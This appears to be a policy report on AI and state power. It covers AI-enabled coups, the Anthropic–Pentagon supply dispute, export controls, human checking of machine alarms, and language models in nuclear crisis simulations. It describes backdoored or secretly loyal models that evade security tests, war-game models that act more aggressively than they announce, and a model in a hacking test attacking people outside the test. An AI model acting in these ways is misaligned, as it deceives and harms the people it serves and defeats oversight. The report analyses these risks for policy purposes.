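Seizing power has usually required many people's cooperation. Soldiers have to occupy the ministries, technicians keep the broadcasts running, and officials continue paying the army. Any of them can refuse or stall. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, enough lawmakers got inside to vote the decree down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

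Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research group Forethought, argue that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup normally needs, so that a few plotters, or even one, could take over an established democracy. The most direct risk factor they describe is AI that is openly loyal to one person. If a president or general replaces staff with systems that obey whoever heads the institution, an order to arrest the opposition no longer passes through anyone who might object. The loyalty could also be hidden. The head of an AI company could train a model to serve him secretly, so that it passes the army's security tests and acts for him only once the army depends on it. If that model then helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents*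 (2024) that a simple kind of hidden behaviour can be trained into a model. Their model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when they gave it as 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. However, a date is a much simpler trigger than the interests of a particular person.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few officials or executives might have access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, and use it to gain enough power to stage a coup.

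All this depends on AI that is more capable than today's and installed in many more places. Steckler points out that people still have to launch, load and switch on most military equipment, which limits a human plotter as much as a rogue AI. But a coup needs only enough force to hold a few buildings in the capital, and delay or confusion everywhere else. Software that sorts intelligence, routes orders and drafts messages could cause that confusion long before robots could provide the necessary force.

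Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write rules against misuse that bind their own executives, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to share their strongest systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, to oversee the leading AI companies more closely, and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Many of these rules would be hard to put in place because they would bind the people who have to adopt them. A president who already wants a loyal AI staff will not sign them, so they have to be in force before such a president takes office.

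In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter said that a human coup could also open the way for an AI with its own aims, because the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and would have few people left to monitor it.

### Suppliers: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A private supplier also has power over the forces that use its product, though that power is less obvious. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best-documented test of how much power a supplier has. Most of the facts about the dispute come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin lists what neither side contested.

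American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

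On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree and threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk if he did not. Congress created that label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

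Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth went further and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even on civilian work. He made the designation formal in early March, under two laws. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it, was still emailing Amodei about contract language and told him "we are very close here".

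The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint, not a company, should decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders offered to make exceptions to their limits only if the Pentagon called them in real time to ask. Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. He argued that a supplier the military cannot do without creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. This is a strong argument, because no officer should have to call a company for permission in the middle of an operation.

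Amodei presented the restrictions as limits of the product. Anthropic's tests had not shown Claude to be reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and he argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

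Anthropic had little power over the models it had delivered. It could not see what military users asked Claude, change the model or shut it down. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or detecting a breach. It controlled only the training of each model before delivery, the terms of sale, and whether to supply the next one.

The two designations led to two lawsuits, both filed on 9 March, with opposite results. The dates in the table come from Lin's order, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

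| | San Francisco, district court | Washington, appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation during a war |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
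| Reasoning | Unlawful retaliation for criticism, no fair hearing, no evidence of likely sabotage | Weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job |

Writing for the majority in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas warned that "overly constrained" models might shut down and cause operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). He also thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

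By then, according to a filing by Anthropic's lawyers quoted by Law & Crime, the Pentagon had dropped its claim that the company held an "operational veto" over deployed models. It now said it was concerned that Anthropic might secretly build in limits before delivery and that the Pentagon's tests might miss them. This is the same problem as hidden loyalty, and the concern is reasonable, but it applies to anyone who trains a model and so is a poor reason to exclude one company. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, and said that a lack of trust set Anthropic apart. A supplier that openly opposes certain uses may have more motive to build in limits, but the customer also knows from those objections where to look for them.

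Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case. The court had not answered by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could therefore still keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

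### Foreign governments

Countries that rely on another country's models can lose access to them because of a dispute they have no part in. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes one such case. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The rule covered foreigners working legally in the United States. The reported reason was that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, which exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

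Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Companies and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning, some in the middle of a task. Those using the models through a big cloud platform also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platform. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners from the licence rule for Mythos, which otherwise went only to approved American institutions. International access to Fable returned on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

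The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Woodward and Rogoyski report no power station or hospital failures because of it. It matters more as a precedent, because Washington had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Its earlier export controls covered chips and, briefly, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone can copy and run. The Commerce Department published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. Other leading developers have reportedly since accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Limiting Mythos to approved institutions may have been sensible, but it is also a mild form of the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

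Few countries can avoid this exposure. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all 50 top-ranked foundation models. American companies have a strong reason to keep serving foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue, but in June the government overrode that incentive within days.

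Satellite navigation is a fairly close parallel. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. An AI model is harder to replace with a domestic one, because a two-year-old model may not be able to defend against an attacker using a current one, whereas ships can still find their position with a ten-year-old satellite.

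### What the remedies cost

Each remedy restrains some of the people who might misuse AI and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Whom it restrains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Leaders and insiders | Delay, and one absent official can block a proper order |
| Models that refuse unlawful orders | Leaders and insiders | They may also refuse lawful ones |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Suppliers and their staff | Companies must show outsiders their most valuable secrets |
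| Several suppliers | Any one supplier | Fitting and testing every model separately in secret systems |
| Contract terms | Whichever side accepts the limit | Hard to enforce, and a quarrel can end the supply |
| Domestic models | Foreign governments | Billions in spending, probably for a weaker model |
| State ownership | Suppliers | More power for the leader who controls the state |

Requiring several people to approve an order is the oldest of these ideas. It makes unlawful orders harder to carry out, but it can also delay lawful ones. Suppose one senior officer in ten would go along with an unlawful order, and each officer answers a call within five minutes 95 per cent of the time. If three officers must all agree, a plotter who approaches three at random succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, but a proper order gets through in time only 86 per cent of the time. If any two of the three are enough,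 proper orders get through 99 per cent of the time, but the plotter succeeds about once in 36 attempts. A leader who picks the officers can get around both rules, so somebody outside the leader's control has to appoint enough of them that the leader's own picks cannot approve an order.

A model that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the friction that the South Korean soldiers provided. But models can also refuse when they shouldn't. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic arranged a fix, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A similar refusal during a battle could get people killed. The developer would also have to decide in advance what the law forbids, when even the courts in the Anthropic dispute reached opposite results. A short list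 of forbidden acts, such as using force to stop a parliament from meeting, would be much easier to write and test than a general duty to obey the law.

Audits can find hidden loyalties, but only with deep access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data. An army that buys a model without its weights and training data is in the same position as the fourth team. A company that hands them over risks their theft. Even with full access, a clean audit would be weak evidence against a loyalty hidden more skillfully.

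Buying from several suppliers would have spared the Pentagon its trouble in replacing Claude, but it is no safeguard against a demand that every supplier accepts. Hegseth's January memorandum told his staff to put permission for "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and five companies on those terms would restrain a leader no more than one does. Having five American suppliers doesn't protect a foreign customer either, because the Commerce Department can send instructions to all of them.

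Contract terms are the easiest remedy and can protect either side. A buyer could require notice before a supplier withdraws a model, and a supplier could forbid certain uses. A notice clause would not have helped anyone in June 2026, because a government order overrides it. Anthropic's limits on use relied on a customer to comply when Anthropic could not see that customer's conduct.

Domestic models would address that problem, but Woodward and Rogoyski judge that no country besides the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models. They expect one training run to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and a large one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly 40 billion. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects in one index involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates got its partnership by accepting American export conditions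 and limits on cooperation with China.

Smaller countries could more realistically store the weights of an open model, which anyone may download, and run it in their own data centres. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. No foreign government can switch the copy off, but it will probably be weaker than the leading models. British and American government testers had AI models attack a simulated company network in which a full break-in took 32 steps. The Chinese open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached between 28 and 29. That test measured the ability to attack, but much routine defence, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, needs less skill. A country could use the open model for that work and buy access to the best foreign models for the rest.

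State ownership would give the government the most control. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as people in all areas. Other proposals would give the government command without ownership, as Hegseth threatened to do with the Defense Production Act. Owning shares does not by itself give the government command. When Washington took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to have no seat on the board. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, thinks the government can get control more cheaply by holding the weights of open models, since no supplier can take them back. He is right about the advantage of holding the weights, but he also assumes that open models have caught up with the best closed ones, which the Kimi K3 test contradicts for hacking.

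Both forms of state control solve the Pentagon's problem, but in doing so they make the leader's problem worse. Anthropic's refusal was clumsy and legally contested, and it protected Americans from surveillance only until the Pentagon had another supplier. But it forced the government to argue its case in public and in court. A state-owned developer would be unlikely to refuse or sue. If a government took over a developer, the legislature would need its own inspectors, with access to the weights and a record of every order. It would have to appoint them before the transfer, while the executive still needed the legislature's consent.

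## Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

Nearly every policy on AI in military command, including the American promise to keep a human "in the loop", assumes that someone will notice when the machine is wrong. Officers recognized the best-known nuclear false alarms of the Cold War as errors, but in 2003 American missile crews trusted their computers and shot down two friendly aircraft. The outcome depended mostly on whether people had evidence that had not passed through the faulty equipment, and enough time to look at it.

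### Nuclear false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missiles, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. The Pentagon and two other command centres saw the same thing, so it did not look like a local fault. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that officers had practised for this kind of attack, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, although the president was not aboard.

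The apparent attack was test data that had got into the live system and ran for three minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD needed eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) puts the turning point at six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. Officers also checked with the radar sites, which had detected nothing, and relations with Moscow were calm enough to make a surprise attack seem unlikely.

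The officers rejected a warning that specialists still could not fully explain months later. Hartinger (1980), the general in charge of NORAD, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both. In most accounts, though, a technician caused the warning by loading a training tape by mistake.

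The next serious failure produced a much less convincing warning. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the officers called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but they still sent bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's screen showed missiles too.

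Within minutes, all the command centres had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different centres saw different numbers. In *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memo to President Carter, Defense Secretary Harold Brown also reported that at one point the display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. He wrote that the officers were suspicious from the start because the boards that showed the computer's output also showed the sensors' own readings, which were blank.

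A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other centres caused the false alarm. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent an attack message with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. Programmers installed a fix, but it did not catch the fault when it recurred on 6 June, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

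One of these warnings nearly reached the president. According to a memoir by Robert Gates, quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call at three in the morning to say that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the assistant rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour better.

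Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had never been close to nuclear war, because people had caught the machines' mistakes. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, was less reassured. He argued that officers might have been jumpier if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been worse (National Security Archive). The senators themselves questioned whether the officers would have recognised a real attack if it had followed a burst of stray data. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

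The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came at a bad time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, as the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes, and Petrov's orders were to pass any warning up the chain of command. He had reason to doubt this one because it showed only a few missiles and the satellite system was new. Ground radars had also still not confirmed the launch minutes later, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. The lack of confirmation meant little at first, because radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Petrov also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", so even he may not have known which reason was decisive.

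These cases are encouraging but few. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, lists five serious alarms between October 1979 and June 1980, and Petrov's makes six. If people wrongly believed one such alarm in nine, they would still get six in a row right about half the time. Six cases are therefore too few to show that people are reliable enough for a decision that could start a nuclear war.

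### When crews believed the computer

Air defence crews often have much less time. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. The Patriot computers had classed the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. British investigators found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a series of failures by people and machines that began with an error by the automated system and got worse because of a habit of relying on its automatic settings.

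The Patriot crews also faced an error that was harder to catch. In June 1980 there were no incoming missiles, and the sensors showed none. In Iraq a real aircraft was approaching, so another radar would only have confirmed that something was there. To catch the mistake, the crews needed different information, such as a flight plan or a working signal from the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. AI that interprets what an object is, or what an enemy intends, would tend to make this kind of error.

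Teaching crews to distrust the computer would not solve the problem either. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the system. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

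### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary, based on features such as its wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice supposedly came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, which had either finished extensive testing or was still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

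Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. But the differences are modest, and changing an answer was often the right choice.

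In their later study, Kahn and colleagues directly measured how often people follow an AI's wrong advice. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, people could find the right answer by looking carefully. When the AI's advice in those rounds was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 per cent. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparison group changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

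Training may explain the gap, but the study can't establish that. The cadets started out better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but people who get into West Point differ from their peers in other ways too.

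Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials suggests that the analysis included everyone who got AI advice in the easier rounds, even those who had nothing to change because their first answer already agreed with it. If so, the figures for wrong advice are too low, because someone who has already chosen the wrong answer can't be misled into it.

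Officers on duty might do worse than these cadets for several reasons. The cadets had to answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the machine's classification first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when a system is almost always accurate, as an established warning system would probably be. The experiment did not test whether people notice an attack when the machine raises no alarm.

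The adviser in these experiments also did no more than name the aircraft's side. A language model can give reasons, answer objections and write a fluent summary, so it may be more persuasive when it is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that specialists wanted more psychological research on how people respond to different ways of presenting information and options, with and without AI. Experiments on aircraft silhouettes can't take the place of that research, even with officers as participants.

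### What a second sensor is worth

How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks and 1,000 false alarms. Only about 1 per cent of alarms would signal a real attack, even though the sensor is rarely wrong.

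If a second sensor of the same quality makes mistakes unrelated to the first's, both will give a false alarm on the same day only about once in a million days. When both report an attack, it is then real about 91 per cent of the time. But if a tenth of the false alarms affect both sensors, there will be about 100 double false alarms in a million days, and the share of joint reports that are real falls to 9 per cent. The table also shows the results for a crisis, when the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000 a day.

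| What reports an attack | Chance that it is real on a quiet day | Chance that it is real in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Two sensors with unrelated mistakes | 91% | 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 9% | 91% |
| Two sensors read by one AI model that makes every mistake on both | 1% | 50% |

These numbers are invented, and the false alarm rate is probably generous. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 occasions in 1979 when officers had to evaluate a possible threat to North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. The calculation still shows why those officers were right to doubt warnings at first, and why doing so would be riskier in a crisis.

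The last row is an extreme case, but a single AI model that reads both the satellite and the radar data would move the system towards it. The number of errors the two readings share will matter more than the accuracy of each. If the model's training data lacked an unusual kind of rocket launch, it could misread that launch on both sensors. It might also mistake a hot spot in the satellite data for a missile, then treat a faint radar echo as confirmation.

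A better model could make a double alarm less trustworthy. Suppose new software cuts each sensor's false alarms by nine tenths, to one day in 10,000, but half of those that remain now affect both sensors. A double alarm on a quiet day would then mean a real attack only 16 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the older sensors, which were less accurate but made unrelated mistakes. Engineers who tested each sensor separately would report a tenfold improvement and miss the shared false alarms.

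The same reasoning applies to the officer, who is in effect another sensor. Even an experienced, careful officer adds almost no new evidence by agreeing with the model's summary, unless they also look at the raw radar track.

### Designs that help, and tests that would settle it

The repairs after June 1980 mostly gave people evidence that would stay reliable if a part failed. NORAD stopped using attack messages to test its lines and installed a display that showed its staff what they were sending. New programs checked that each outgoing message matched the data behind it. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft. Brown had the command centres keep voice lines open between them so that officers could quickly identify a false display. These measures made false alarms easier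 to recognise, but GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, testimony given a few years later, found that false events had continued.

AI warning systems could follow the same principle by using one model for the satellites and another for the radars, trained on different data by different teams. Officers could also record their own judgement before they see the machine's, as the participants in the experiments did. Recording it would take a few seconds, which officers have in missile warning but perhaps not in a Patriot battery.

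Written explanations are less certain to help. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the best designs made people check the output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. A paragraph from a language model explaining its warning of an attack might therefore do more harm than a plain display of speed, altitude and heat.

Engineers could measure shared errors fairly easily by collecting 100 harmless events that the satellite model mistook for missiles and checking how often the radar model made the same mistake at the same time. If the two models' errors were unrelated and as rare as in the calculation, the radar model would probably repeat none of the 100 mistakes, whereas it would repeat about ten if the models shared a tenth of their errors. Collecting 100 events should not take long, judging by the number of possible threats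 NORAD had to evaluate around 1980.

Testing the officers would be harder. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat their experiment with sergeants, experienced officers, other military branches and whole teams. A realistic version would have duty crews work ordinary shifts with an accurate AI system that made a rare, plausible mistake. Some crews would see only sensor data, some would also see the model's classification, and some would get a written assessment from a language model. The trials would need to simulate real attacks too, because otherwise a crew could get a perfect score by dismissing every alarm.

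The tests would also have to be large. To be 95 per cent confident that crews miss fewer than one error in 100, testers would need to see them catch about 300 in a row. The tests would have to run on a separate copy of the warning system, like the one NORAD built for $16 million after test data in its live computers set off a false alarm in November 1979.

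## How AI models behave when given strategic decisions

How often officers would need to catch an AI system's mistakes depends on how the system behaves in a crisis. Researchers have tested this by having language models play national leaders or recommend what a state should do. The two most thorough studies so far are *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), which ran a tournament of simulated nuclear crises, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put about 9,500 questions to eight models. Models readily chose nuclear threats in both, but the studies differ widely on how often models would use the weapons. The best evidence on systems that can act on their own comes from a British hacking test in July 2026, in which a model attacked people unconnected to the test.

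In a 2024 war game, Rivera and colleagues had models run fictional countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year Lamparth and colleagues also compared models with national security experts in a war game about a crisis between the United States and China, which offered no nuclear options. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they "can be". The models in both studies are now several generations old.

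### Payne's nuclear tournament

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War. One state had better technology, and the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for resources and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike.

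On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender through protests and conventional attacks to all-out nuclear war. Payne adapted them from the "escalation ladder" that the strategist Herman Kahn described in 1965. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not Payne's scores, which ran from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 as the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield). To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action was replaced was told it was an accident. At least one such accident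 happened in 86 per cent of games.

The table converts Payne's percentages into counts. Each model appeared 14 times, counting the game against its own copy twice, but the wins include only games against the other two models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear threats, alerts or demonstrations | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 12 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
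| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 9 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The second row may overstate how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne counts every action scored at 450 or more, which includes threats of strategic strikes, scored at 850. A model that went straight from conventional war to such a threat would be counted even if it never used a nuclear weapon.

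GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under deadlines. In open-ended games it reached the tactical level in one of six appearances and lost all four matches against other models. With a deadline it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of them, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. In one game it acted with restraint for most of 18 turns, then on the last turn chose a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Payne warns that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have made the difference. The number of games is also small.

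Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. No model chose any of these, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats and strikes.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to surrender, or that models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The game itself is another possible cause. Some scenarios included a warning that a leader who backed down could lose allies, and at least one described the rising power's opportunity as one that might not come again. Every match also had a winner, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to surrender, whereas a real president might accept losing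 a province to avoid losing a city.

The models' messages to each other were not very reliable. At low levels of conflict, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels 70 per cent of its actions were more aggressive than announced, and near the top 60 per cent were. This pattern helped it win open-ended games. A government that followed advice from such a model in a real crisis would find it hard to convince the other side that it meant a strike to be limited.

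### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, asked models separate questions instead of running a game. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers filled in different real countries and varied some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models, shuffling the order of the answer options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

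In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

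GPT-5.2 took part in both studies and reached the level of tactical use in 9 of its 14 tournament appearances. Some of the gap comes from the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. Over that many turns, a model with a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games. The figure across Payne's three models was 76 per cent. Even if that count includes some mere threats, facing an armed opponent turn after turn probably made the models more aggressive than answering one question did.

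The studies agree more closely on threats. A model that made a nuclear threat on one turn in ten would make at least one threat in about 81 per cent of 16-turn games, which is fairly close to the share Payne found.

The studies' findings differ more on the character of individual models. Payne describes Claude as "a calculating hawk" and Gemini as "the madman". In the benchmark, a later Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, though it rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A newer and larger Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation. It chose no escalation 58 per cent of the time, more than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other. Payne's labels therefore seem to apply only to one version of a model in one kind of test, and a defence ministry should not use them to choose a supplier.

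The finding about concessions may also depend on the format. Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample of prompts with "None of the above" added as an option. In arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. Models can evidently suggest concessions when a deal is on offer, though Payne's players never did under threat.

The models often changed their answers when asked the same question again, which is the most important result for anyone who wants advice from one. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, this happened on 42 per cent. An officer who asks once sees one confident answer and cannot know that asking again might produce the opposite. Gemini's record shows that a model can also answer consistently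 and still lack restraint.

The country being advised mattered more than the wording. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 8 percentage points at most. Some of the difference may be sensible, because countries have different doctrines. A quarter of the answers for China, for example, mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But the difference complicates Hays's proposal to simulate an adversary's reactions. A planner who asked a model to play North Korea would get far more nuclear threats than one who asked it to play the United States, and could not easily tell whether they reflected insight into North Korea or a stereotype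 of it.

### How much the games prove

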